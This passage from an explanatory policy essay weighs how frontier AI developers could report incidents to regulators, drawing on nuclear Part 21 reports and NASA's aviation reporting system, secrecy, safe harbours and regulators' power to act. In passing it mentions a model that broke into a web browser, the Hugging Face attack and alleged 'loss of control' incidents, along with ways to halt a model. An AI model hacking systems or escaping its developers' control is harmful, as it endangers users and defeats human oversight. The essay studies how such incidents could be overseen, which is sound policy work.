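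Arnold and Llerena would ask for brief reports on a wide range of incidents and more demanding ones on a narrower group. If writing a full report would interfere with containing the problem, the developer could send a simple notice first. They would allow relaxed timelines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. Relaxed timelines make sense for the details but may be too slow for the first notice, which could warn other developers.

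### Trade secrets and dangerous knowledge

The NRC publishes Part 21 reports on its website. Anyone can read which company supplied a faulty part and which plants may have it, although the company can ask the NRC to withhold trade secrets. Publication lets a plant find out about a defect without waiting for its supplier to call.

AI reports are mostly secret. California exempts both incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency agency need only publish an annual account that combines incidents and leaves out names. Secrecy is easier to justify for these reports than for one saying that a pump seal leaks after 12 days, which few people could use to do harm. A report describing how a model broke into a web browser might help a criminal do the same before the browser's maker repaired the flaw.

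Secrecy also protects developers from competitors, and it can be hard to tell why a developer is withholding information. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect may also be relevant to a model's risks.

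Kolt and colleagues would let only governments see details of a model's training data, hardware and design. An incident report for other developers and independent experts might describe how someone misused a model without revealing how the company built it. Within government, a biological finding could go to biosecurity specialists and a hacking method to a cyber agency.

Evaluators already handle information in a similar way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public material to information that only a few METR staff may see. Kwon and Casper note that bank, drug and nuclear regulators also check companies' confidential information without publishing it, though this requires secure premises and expert staff.

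Too much secrecy would defeat part of the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that outside experts were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face breach, and that officials should be able to warn companies with vulnerable software. Developers could write two versions of each report, a full one for the regulator and a short public one. The regulator would have the final say on what to leave out of the public version.

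### Could reports be used against the companies that send them?

Aviation has a voluntary reporting system that was designed to address this fear. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

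The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the FAA and others about hazards, and put reports in a public database.

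People who report also get limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally enters restricted airspace and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find that she broke the rules, but it will not normally fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if she acted deliberately, committed a crime, had an accident or was not competent to fly. She also loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years.

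The system has collected around two million reports, so immunity and a neutral recipient seem to encourage people to file them. The number of accidents it has prevented is unknown. Report counts also don't measure how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

A similar system for AI could work well for individual engineers, but a company's identity would be harder to hide. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, and Kolt and colleagues warn that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it describes. NASA's system also supplements the manufacturers' duty under 21.3. An AI developer that could choose what to report might leave out the most embarrassing cases.

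Developers have reason to fear reporting. Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that does not. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and the suit does not show that OpenAI would have fared better by disclosing less, but other companies' lawyers will probably take note of it.

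Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects companies from liability arising from their reports, along with penalties for false or careless reporting. Representative Moran's bill offers a version of this. A safe harbour should protect the report but not the conduct it describes. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it first.

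*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding framework, proposes separate protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. They would be safe from lawsuits and losing their accounts if they disclosed flaws responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this in contracts without waiting for a law.

### Could anyone act on a report?

When the NRC learns of a dangerous defect, it can order a plant to make changes or suspend its licence. The FAA can ground an entire type of aircraft, as it did with the MD-11. An AI regulator with similar powers might order a developer to disconnect a model from the internet, return to an earlier snapshot or stop staff from using the model. These orders could take effect much faster than an order to replace bearings, as long as nobody had copied the weights.

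The state agencies that receive AI reports have no express power to give such orders. California's emergency agency can pass an incident report to the governor or the legislature. It is also unclear how many staff at these agencies could judge a technical report on a frontier model. Kolt and colleagues say a recipient needs secure systems, technical skill, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond.

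State attorneys general may have some influence over OpenAI by another route. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the company's restructuring, describes 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained before allowing the change. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when making safety and security decisions. But this requirement applies only to OpenAI and does not specify what directors must do about a dangerous model.

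The federal government has more expertise. By June 2026 its AI testing centre, CAISI, had extended its voluntary testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That month the White House set up a framework for early government access, which is also voluntary. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to block foreign citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Federal officials can therefore restrict a model quickly. But export controls govern who may access a technology, so they would be an awkward way to make an American company repair a model that its own staff use.

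Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model or withdraw it from use, and gives the FAA as his example. Such an agency would also need a named person at each developer who could carry out its orders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes leave it unclear who has authority to decide. Part 21 avoids this problem by having responsible officers.
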